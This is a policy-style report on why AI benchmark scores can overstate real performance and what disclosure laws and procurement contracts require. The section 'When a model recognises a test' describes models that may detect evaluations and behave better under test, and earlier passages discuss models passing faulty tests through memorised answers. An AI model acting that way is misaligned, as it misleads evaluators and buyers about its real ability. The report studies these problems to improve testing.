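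These findings cast doubt on very high scores. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 84%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95%, which on the full set means it passed at least 57 of the faulty problems. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

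OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some faults made problems too hard, but others let incomplete solutions pass.

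One washing machine used unusually little energy at exactly the two official test loads. Its maker knew those weights in advance, just as carmakers knew every second of the official driving schedule. A model that has memorized test answers is a close counterpart, except that it can give those answers without solving the problems, whereas the machine still had to wash the clothes.

The usual countermeasure is a sequestered test, whose questions the tester keeps secret. However, if the model runs on the developer's servers, the tester must send every question to the developer. Secrecy also hides the tester's mistakes. OpenAI found the faults in both benchmarks only because it could read the problems and the answers. A tester could use each set of questions once and then publish it, but would have to keep paying for new ones.

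### The best of 27 versions

New questions are not enough if developers can choose which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and that Google had tested 10 over roughly the same period. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

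Luck alone can produce a good score if a developer tries often enough. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error of the identical copies overlapped and that any developer could test several versions. It estimated the gain from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, though their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena said the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary. *Feedback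 on Figure 7*, a technical note, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Singh and several co-authors worked at Cohere, which develops competing models, and LMArena depends on people trusting its rankings.

The size of the gain from luck depends mainly on the number of votes. If all the versions are equally good and their measured scores follow a bell curve, the expected result is:

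best score = true score + c × standard error

Here c is about 0.6 for two versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. Picking the best of many versions therefore gives a real advantage, but luck alone would not produce 100 points.

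The same trick would gain less on a fixed set of questions. The fictional case-file assistant from the previous section averages 90% on 200 medium-length files with five runs each. Its score has a standard error of about 0.7 points between repeats of the whole test, so the best of 27 attempts would be about 91.4%. A developer could gain more by choosing among 27 different versions, because it would also be selecting for versions that happen to suit those files.

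The US government accused Hyundai and Kia of similarly selecting results in their road-resistance tests. Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena publish every score and allow each developer only about three private versions at a time. Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions and withdraw them. But if a developer releases a model after testing it privately, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

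Collecting new votes after a developer has chosen a version removes the effect of luck on its score, but the developer still benefits from having chosen a style that voters like. Private testing also gives developers examples of voters' questions that they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, also warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and topics popular on the site.

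### A version that customers could not get

Meta entered an "experimental" chat version of its Llama 4 model Maverick on Chatbot Arena that differed from the version it released. The experimental version came second, while the released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

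Meta acknowledged using an experimental version and denied training on test questions. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports his explanation that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score in such a table could be accurate even though no customer could get one model that achieved them all.

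Test scores can mislead even when the developer and the tester are open about the conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes a December 2024 test of a preview of OpenAI's o3 on abstract puzzles. The preview scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at its low setting. That setting may have used a different amount of computing from the preview's 76% run, but someone who bought o3 because of the December result got a weaker product.

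Appliance and car labels have had the same problem. One dishwasher maker told laboratories to remove a rack that customers would keep, and Ford labelled its C-Max Hybrid with the mileage of a sleeker car. Ford's choice was legal, which shows that the rules have to specify which version to test.

A developer can also keep the model the same and improve the software around it, called the harness. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone could move GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A strict memory limit can also lower a score by shutting down a task that would otherwise have succeeded, as Anthropic explains in a study of one programming benchmark.

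The tester's best precaution against gaming is to open an ordinary customer account and use the default settings. Endpoint audits can then help check whether other customers get the same model. The precaution fails if the host recognises the tester's account and gives it better service, so the tester should use several accounts or borrow a deployer's. The host could still change the product a week after the test.

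### A compiler tuned to its benchmark

The computer industry has dealt with similar problems for much longer. The consortium SPEC publishes benchmarks that measure how fast processors run a set of real programs. Testers first use a compiler to translate each program into processor instructions, and a good compiler can make the program run much faster on the same chip.

In February 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had sped up one test program with an optimization that relied on advance knowledge of the program's code and data and would help few other programs. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports an estimate that this could raise a processor's overall score for integer calculations by 9%. SPEC calculates that score by multiplying the results of ten programs and taking the tenth root, so a 9% gain from this program alone would require it to run about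 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰).

SPEC stopped publishing results that relied on the optimisation. It kept the existing ones for reference but attached a warning to each, as ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* describes. An AI tester could do the same with scores that developers had gamed. If it deleted them, buyers who had relied on a score might never learn what was wrong with it.

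SPEC's rules contain safeguards that an AI test could copy. Any optimisation must improve programs beyond those in the benchmark, and customers must be able to obtain every component. Testers may tune the settings for each program to get a "peak" result, but must also publish a "base" result that uses common settings for the whole set. Under a similar rule, Meta could have published its best score on each benchmark, but only beside the scores of a single released model.

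The rules depend on testers being honest. SPEC has no independent auditors and relies on peer review and on others being able to repeat the test. The affected compilers date from 2022 and 2023, so some tainted results stood for well over a year. By the time of the ruling, newer versions of the compiler no longer seemed to use the trick. An AI developer might have replaced its model several times in that period. Publishing the test programs makes results easy to check but also lets compiler writers study the programs, and the only lasting solution is to replace them. SPEC retired this set in November 2026, nine years after the year in its name.

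### When a model recognises a test

Some AI models show signs of recognising evaluations. Volkswagen programmed its diesels to detect emissions tests, but a model can come to recognise evaluations without anyone programming it to. If it then behaves differently, its score describes its performance in tests rather than in ordinary use. Suppose a model rechecks its answers when a request looks like an exam and gets 96% right, but gets only 90% right in ordinary work. Adding more exam-like questions would make the 96% estimate more precise without revealing the lower accuracy in ordinary work.

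Testers can make the questions look like normal work by including duplicate pages, spelling mistakes and dull requests. They can also change one suspicious feature at a time, as the ANTICSS researchers did with appliances, and see whether the score changes more than it should. But a stable score is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the model may have recognised that both versions were tests.

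### Who could check the figures?

Developers don't seem to invent scores routinely. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with results from its own tests. For every leading model it examined, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But the questions are public, and training on them would raise both scores equally. The comparison is also weak evidence about more complicated tests, where developers have more settings to choose.

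There are four main candidates for checking a label based on realistic load:

| Who tests | Cost | Speed | Independence | Access to the product sold | Privacy of deployers' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with spot checks | Lowest | Results at launch | Low, except in the checks | Full, but it may test another version | Good if it uses invented files |
| Accredited laboratory | Moderate, probably paid by the developer | At launch if it gets early access | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Good if it uses an ordinary account | Good if it uses invented files |
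| Public tester with secret data | High, mostly public money | Slow if there is a queue | High | Limited if developers submit models voluntarily | Real files must leave the deployer |
| Deployers, after purchase | Small for each, mostly staff time | Months after launch | High, if they choose the sample themselves | Complete | Files can stay where they are |

Inspectors could spot-check developers' figures, as they do for the US fuel-economy label. The penalty for a false figure has to be large enough to make up for the low chance of a check. If an inspector examines one figure in ten and always recognises a false one, a developer that gains $10 million from a false figure will lose money on average only if the penalty exceeds $100 million.

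The inspector would also need its own questions, because rerunning the developer's would reproduce any contamination, just as repeating Hyundai's laboratory test would have reproduced its error. But new questions add uncertainty. If the developer and the inspector each ran 200 different questions five times, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points for the fictional assistant. The inspector could detect a ten-point exaggeration but would usually miss a three-point one.

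Accreditation means that an outside body has confirmed a laboratory's competence. It doesn't make the laboratory independent, because a company that can choose between laboratories may prefer the most lenient. Accreditation also wouldn't have prevented the dishwasher trick.

AI companies already use outside evaluators for safety tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding this work but that many people question the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run every benchmark a developer reports at launch and commit in advance to publishing the results. If a developer wanted its own harness used, the auditor would also use a standard one. The auditors would ideally be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors, so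 that no single funder could close an auditor by withdrawing. The companies would have no seats on the auditors' boards. This arrangement would be a practical basis for a label, because auditors could test a model before its release and later repeat part of the test through a customer account.

### NIST's secret tests

NIST (2026) announced a public version of this service on 27 July. In its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps secret. Organisations with unpublished data can also propose a task and learn how well leading models perform it.

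The evaluation started with three image-analysis tasks. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model in August 2026, and NIST doesn't appear to have added others since. It is an unnamed "example model", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as open source and dates to autumn 2025. Lower figures are better on all three measures:

| Task | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
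| Tell whether an electrical measurement shows two quantum dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Check whether genetic variants have been identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Tell whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

In genetics, the example model did slightly worse than random guessing, which should average about 0.5 because the measure gives equal weight to wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. Results from one unnamed model can show that the test procedure works, but they can't help anyone choose a product.

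NIST publishes the results of every submitted system and names the organisation that submitted it, so a developer can't withdraw a bad score as it could on Chatbot Arena. But participation is voluntary, and a developer that expects a low score has good reason not to submit its system.

The programme will also take time to grow. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans four phases that would eventually cover hundreds of tasks, but gives no dates and says progress will depend on capacity and interest. NIST tests models in the order it receives them. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page warns that results on the first few tasks may not carry over to new data.

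The hypothetical insurer could in principle submit claim files and a question-answering task. NIST protects submitted data under the US government's rules for sensitive but unclassified information. The insurer would still have to send medical records outside the company, so it would need to remove anything that identified a claimant or find a legal basis for sharing the records. It would learn how accurate the models were, but no current task measures response times or cost under heavy use. A model that a developer submits for testing may also lack the standing instructions and safety filters of the product on sale.

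### Monitoring after purchase

Deployers use the actual product on actual work, so they could provide the most representative evidence. Europe collects such evidence for cars from on-board fuel meters. An AI system can likewise record response times, failed requests and costs automatically, but somebody has to check a sample of its outputs, such as summaries, for correctness.

Suppose 100 insurers each have an adjuster check 50 randomly chosen answers every three months. If the product were right 90% of the time, one insurer's result would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Pooling all 5,000 answers would reduce the margin to about 0.8 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same insurer tend to resemble each other. At $5 of staff time per answer, each round of checks would cost each insurer $250 and the whole group $25,000, about as much as reading the files for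 the fictional label.

The insurers could keep the files and send a central body only the number of answers checked, the number correct, the file lengths, the settings and the response times. This protects claimants much better than sharing records, though a small insurer with one unusual claim should combine that claim with others before reporting.

Pooled results can mislead. An insurer with difficult files will report more errors than one with simple files, so the central body would have to compare results within each type and length of file. Volunteers may differ from other deployers, just as German drivers who logged their fuel differed from company-car drivers. Adjusters will sometimes disagree or miss an error, so it's worth having two people check some of the answers. Because the evidence arrives months after a launch, it can't help the first buyers, and the product may have changed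 by then.

Monitoring would therefore be most useful for deciding what to retest. If a product's label lists 90% for medium-length files and 100 insurers find 82%, an independent tester could buy an account and run new questions on files of that length. The tester could then find out whether the developer had exaggerated, the host had changed the product, or the insurers' files were harder than those in the test.

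## What must developers already tell deployers?

Most deployers have no legal right to know how well an AI product performs under conditions like their own. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating one. Starting no earlier than December 2027, it will require sellers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy a deployer can expect. Developers of the general-purpose models inside such systems must already state the maximum input length, but the Act's list of required information does not include how well the model works at that length. Otherwise, deployers rely on what developers volunteer in model cards and on laws against deceptive advertising, which help only after a company has made a doubtful claim.

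### What model cards were meant to contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release every trained model with a one- or two-page record of how it performs. The paper compared machine learning with electronics, a more mature industry whose datasheets show how a component behaves under different test conditions. Machine learning had no standard stress tests or standard format for reporting the results.

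Their main concern was fairness. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and a single average score hid this. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to break down results by group, and by the equipment and setting people would use. Developers would also choose measures that reflected the model's real-world effects and list unsuitable uses. One suggested warning was "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". A card for the fictional case-file assistant could carry a similar warning about files longer than 100,000 tokens.

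A developer who followed the whole proposal would publish much of the accuracy information in a load profile, but the suggested sections don't mention simultaneous users, response times or cost. Mitchell and colleagues described their list as a starting point and did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

### What developers publish

Large developers now often publish a "system card", a much longer document that also covers safety tests and safeguards. Some report more than headline figures. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave scores on a network-search task at both 256,000 and one million tokens. But developers rarely publish enough for a deployer to repeat a test.

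Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. Several of the results bear directly on effective performance:

| Information disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A policy on versions and their retirement | 7 |
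| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Time and computing needed for a stated task on stated hardware | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies were most willing to publish the scores that help sell a model. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed speed on stated hardware. The three highest scorers all serve enterprises, although another company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that does so. The index also covers whether companies disclose the numerical precision of the models they serve to customers. The overall scores for release practices imply that about seven did.

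The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this partly reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues made several criteria stricter, and only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The models assessed were the flagships of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so some companies may disclose more or less today.

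A larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 individual published scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these entries, 96.5% omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the temperature or the maximum answer length. Changing the maximum answer length alone can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-5.4 on one long-text task.

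Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers 0.0%. The audit draws on a community database, which may lack some settings that developers published in PDFs. A deployer comparing ten products would have to search those same PDFs.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases. Differences in settings or question sets could explain much of the disagreement, so it doesn't mean that anyone invented results. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, when the figure refers to the advanced questions in MATH-500,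 one version of the benchmark.

Better reporting formats don't necessarily cover load. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, leaves response times and computing cost for future work. Cards have also moved away from their original purpose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, which include fairness benchmarks.

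Many smaller developers publish no card. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) reports that 753,881 of the roughly 2.3 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face had no documentation file in December 2025. Hardly anyone uses most of these models, so the problem is smaller than it sounds. In a sample of 100 models downloaded at least once but fewer than 100,000 times, eight had no documentation.

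### NIST's draft templates

In July 2026, NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard for model cards and similar documents. The standard is voluntary, and "shall" in its text means only that a company must do something before claiming that its document conforms.

The basic template for models has eight main fields. The only required one identifies the model. Governance is recommended, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional. The draft also contains a more detailed version, called the default profile, that is meant to suit most developers:

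| Information about performance | Status in the default profile |
|---|---|
| Test methods | Recommended |
| Measures and results | Recommended |
| Limits that tests revealed and users might not expect | Recommended |
| Performance when data change or someone attacks the model | Optional |
| Stability of the results, including margins of error | Optional |
| Tests by outside organisations | Optional |
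| Performance after deployment | Optional |

A document can conform without any of this information, because a missing recommended field doesn't count as a breach. The profile also has no separate field for input length, number of users, response time or the settings used in a test, though a developer could describe them under test methods.

If the developer of the fictional case-file assistant followed the profile, it could report 96% success on files of 10,000 tokens and leave out the 74% it measured at 600,000. The profile recommends disclosing an unexpected drop like this, but a card that omitted it would still conform.

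Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as only its architecture and parameters. Their draft therefore leaves out guardrails, the filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model. The definition also excludes the host's machines, the standing instructions and the harness. They say they found no principled way to include some of these components without documenting the whole system, and they think there is too little research to support a standard for that.

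This limit is reasonable for describing how a developer built a model, but it doesn't work well for test results. Nobody can test a model's parameters without software to run them, and the choice of harness can change the score considerably. A standard could require developers to name the harness and settings behind each score without requiring them to document the full system.

The most useful part of the draft for deployers may be that anyone can write a profile that adds fields and makes optional ones compulsory. A group of insurers could write one that requires success rates at three file lengths, along with the number of users and the response times. Developers could still ignore it unless customers insisted.

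The draft has several steps left before it becomes a standard. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and planned a "possibly final" revision, which it doesn't appear to have published. After that revision, NIST will submit the document to a US committee that can propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose members may change it further.

### Expected accuracy under the EU AI Act

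The AI Act's strongest disclosure rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit and some kinds of insurance, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules bind the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may be the model's developer, a software company that builds on the model, or a deployer that builds its own system.

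The provider must supply instructions for use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system "and which can be expected", and describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that accuracy. According to the Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must also declare the accuracy measures it used, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life.

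These provisions cover effective performance. If the fictional assistant were a high-risk system, its provider could not simply declare 96% accuracy. The provider knows that success is much lower on the longest files, so file length is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The provisions also cover the whole system, including the guardrails and harness that NIST's draft leaves out.

A court might read "can be expected" strictly, as the Court of Justice read "during use" in the vacuum cleaner case. The AI Act's wording is different, and no court appears to have ruled on it, but a provider that tested only short, tidy files would be taking a risk.

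However, the Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and until they exist each provider can choose its own test. Two companies could both declare 90% accuracy after testing on different files and defining a correct answer differently. The provisions also mostly don't cover response times. Under heavy load, a provider that counts late answers as wrong, as the fictional label does, would have to declare a lower figure than one that ignores delay.

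The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 13 and 15. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

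Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system already on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A provider could therefore launch a product in November 2027 and keep selling it without declaring its expected accuracy. This exemption may not last long, since providers often replace a product's underlying model. Whether a new model counts as a substantial modification will probably depend on how much it changes the system.

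The hypothetical insurer may not benefit. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A tool that helps price a life policy could qualify as high-risk, but one that summarises injury claims probably would not.

### What the EU requires for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude. They have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They require a developer to give certain information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, but not to deployers that only buy a finished application.

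The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum a developer must disclose. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture and number of parameters, the software it needs, and information about its training and test data. The developer must also state the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the Annex gives "context window length" as an example.

The Annex's list has no item for test results or for performance at the maximum size. A developer could satisfy it by writing "1,050,000 tokens", the figure that OpenAI already advertises. The Annex therefore gives a company that wants to process 600,000-token files a figure it could easily have found without the law.

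Article 53, which gives the Annex its legal force, may require more. It says the documentation must give companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A developer that knew its model failed on most long files would struggle to argue that the maximum length alone gave customers that understanding. But the phrase sets no threshold or test, so a company would find it hard to prove that its supplier had disclosed too little.

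The gap could cause trouble for companies that build high-risk systems on somebody else's model. From December 2027, these companies will have to declare the accuracy deployers can expect, but the model's developer has no explicit duty to share the results that would help them estimate it. They will have to run their own tests or negotiate for the data.

### Two cases about accuracy claims

In the United States, deployers can turn to general laws against deceptive advertising, which apply to AI products without any AI-specific rule. Two cases show that these laws can cover the conditions behind a headline figure.

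**Workado**, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that independent tests had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

The FTC explained that the tool's testing did not match its use. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing.

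The settlement, which the FTC finalized in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its products work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It also requires Workado to keep that evidence, tell eligible customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. Workado did not have to pay a fine.

**Pieces Technologies**, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without a fine.

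A rate that low is very hard to prove. If a tester checks a number of summaries and finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one in 100,000, the tester would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At $5 of staff time per check, the checks would cost $1.5 million. A hospital that found no severe errors in 1,000 summaries could conclude only that the rate was below about 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised figure.

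The settlement addresses this problem more directly than most AI disclosure rules. For five years, if Pieces advertises a performance figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. With that explanation, a hospital could see what counted as "severe" and who decided. Pieces must also warn customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

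Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive, and the terms bind only the two companies. The settlements still give other developers a reason to keep evidence for their figures. The law is weaker against a figure that is accurate but unhelpful. A model advertised with a million-token window does accept about a million tokens, so a regulator would have to show that customers reasonably took the claim to mean that the model could also use that much text well. A developer that advertises nothing about long files faces even less legal risk.

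### Predictive tools in US hospitals

The most detailed US rule covers medical software. Hospitals need certified record systems to avoid cuts to some of their federal payments, so the government can influence software companies by setting conditions for certification. Since January 2025, one of those conditions has required companies that supply predictive tools with their record systems to show users 31 facts about each tool.

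The facts include the tool's intended use, uses that call for caution, the data behind it, and how well its predictions performed in testing. The company must also describe how it monitors and updates the tool, and report any results on data from outside its own development process. If it has no such results, it can say so.

Epic's sepsis model, which did much worse at the University of Michigan than in Epic's own figures, shows why this distinction matters. Under the rule, a hospital could at least see whether Epic had any results from other hospitals. But the rule would not have required Epic to test the model elsewhere, and outside researchers exposed the gap before the rule existed.

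The US health department proposed in December 2025 to remove these requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules, and took comments until late February 2026. Under the proposal, each hospital would have to ask for the information itself. Large hospitals may have the staff and bargaining power to get it, so small ones would probably lose more.

### Which rules reach effective performance?

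| Rule | Status | Performance information | Reaches effective performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST draft templates | Voluntary draft | Test results recommended | Only if the developer chooses |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Expected accuracy and what affects it | Yes for accuracy, but with no common test |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Maximum input and output size | Not explicitly |
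| US laws against deceptive claims | In force | Evidence for claims, if a regulator asks | Only for what a company advertises |
| US health-IT rule | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed | Test results, and outside results if they exist | Partly, for predictive tools in certified software |

None of these rules requires a developer to test a product with 200 simultaneous users, repeat each task five times, or publish the slowest response times. If the hypothetical insurer bought a claims assistant in Europe today, the AI Act would not entitle it to an accuracy figure. If it built the assistant on a developer's model, it would be entitled to know the length of the model's context window. Federal purchasing memoranda go further in some respects, but they take effect through US government agencies' contracts. A private insurer that wants test results on files like its own has to ask for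 them before signing a contract.

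## What can a buyer require in a contract?

A buyer can make payment depend on how well an AI product does the buyer's own work, without a new law. US federal agencies must already test AI before buying it, and since October 2026 a standard contract clause has given many of them the right to run their own tests on the live product. Each agency must still decide what level of performance to require and what happens if the product falls short. Private buyers can copy these terms, but small ones may struggle to get a vendor to sign them.

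### Federal agencies must test what they buy

The main US rules are in M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025. It does not cover national security systems or ordinary commercial software that includes some AI, such as a word processor.

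Where practicable, agencies should see a product demonstrated in conditions close to their own, including on their own networks. When they compare bids, they must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let them keep evaluating the product, for example every three or six months. For independent evaluations, agencies must choose the test data themselves. They should withhold this data from the vendor and make it as similar as possible to the data the product handles in use.

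An agency that did all this would have a sequestered and fairly representative test of accuracy. OMB doesn't mention response times, simultaneous users or repeated attempts, though an agency could add them.

The vendor has to provide the access and time needed for the tests. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must supervise closely and, if practicable, get enough detail to reproduce the results. OMB also encourages contracts that require a new version to meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or require the vendor to restore the old version if the new one falls short. OMB leaves the standards to each agency.

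### Model cards without test conditions

In December 2025, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It carries out a presidential order against ideological bias in language models, but it also affects what agencies learn about performance. An agency buying a language model must request the developer's acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; user guidance; and a way to report bad outputs.

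OMB notes that these cards often include benchmark scores, but it does not tell agencies to ask for the harness, settings or input lengths behind the scores. A vendor could meet the request with a card that reported 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using because of its faults.

Agencies may ask for more, including accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and any system prompts, filters or extra training that a reseller has added to the developer's model. They may also use the answers to compare bids if they announce this in advance, so an agency could give credit for scores at stated input lengths. OMB advises agencies to make the requirements material to payment, which would help them end the contract if a vendor refused to correct a breach. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

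Hickok (2026), in the Lawfare article *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves. Vendors can tune their products to popular benchmarks, and because OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards, they can submit generic answers that agencies can't compare. Hickok also objects that agencies have to update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts.

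Hickok is right about the cards. The article also criticizes M-26-04 for omitting the independent evaluation in M-25-22, but this matters less because M-26-04 complements the older memorandum. An agency buying a language model will usually have to follow both. However, neither memorandum directs the agency to compare the vendor's score with its own result. Hickok notes that agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI at the start of 2025. If they had recorded both figures for even a tenth of those, the government would have a lot of evidence on how much advertised and effective performance differ.

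### GSA's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, including a large catalogue called the Schedule. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI products, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). Most of the draft was about protecting government data, but it also covered testing and changes of model.

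GSA first planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts almost immediately. After industry requests, it extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped the clause from that Schedule update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It issued a revised draft in June and the final text at the end of September. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). It took effect on 19 October, and GSA had set no dates for the formal rulemaking.

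| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the government | Its own benchmarks, on the product as deployed | Same |
| Tools for running those tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Access to a replacement model before the switch | Reasonable effort to give 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Same, with a looser rule if another company retires the model |
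| Notice of a change that worsens performance | Within seven days of identifying it | Same |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing the product | Reasonable costs, after termination for ideological bias | At most 25% of the order, after termination for cause |

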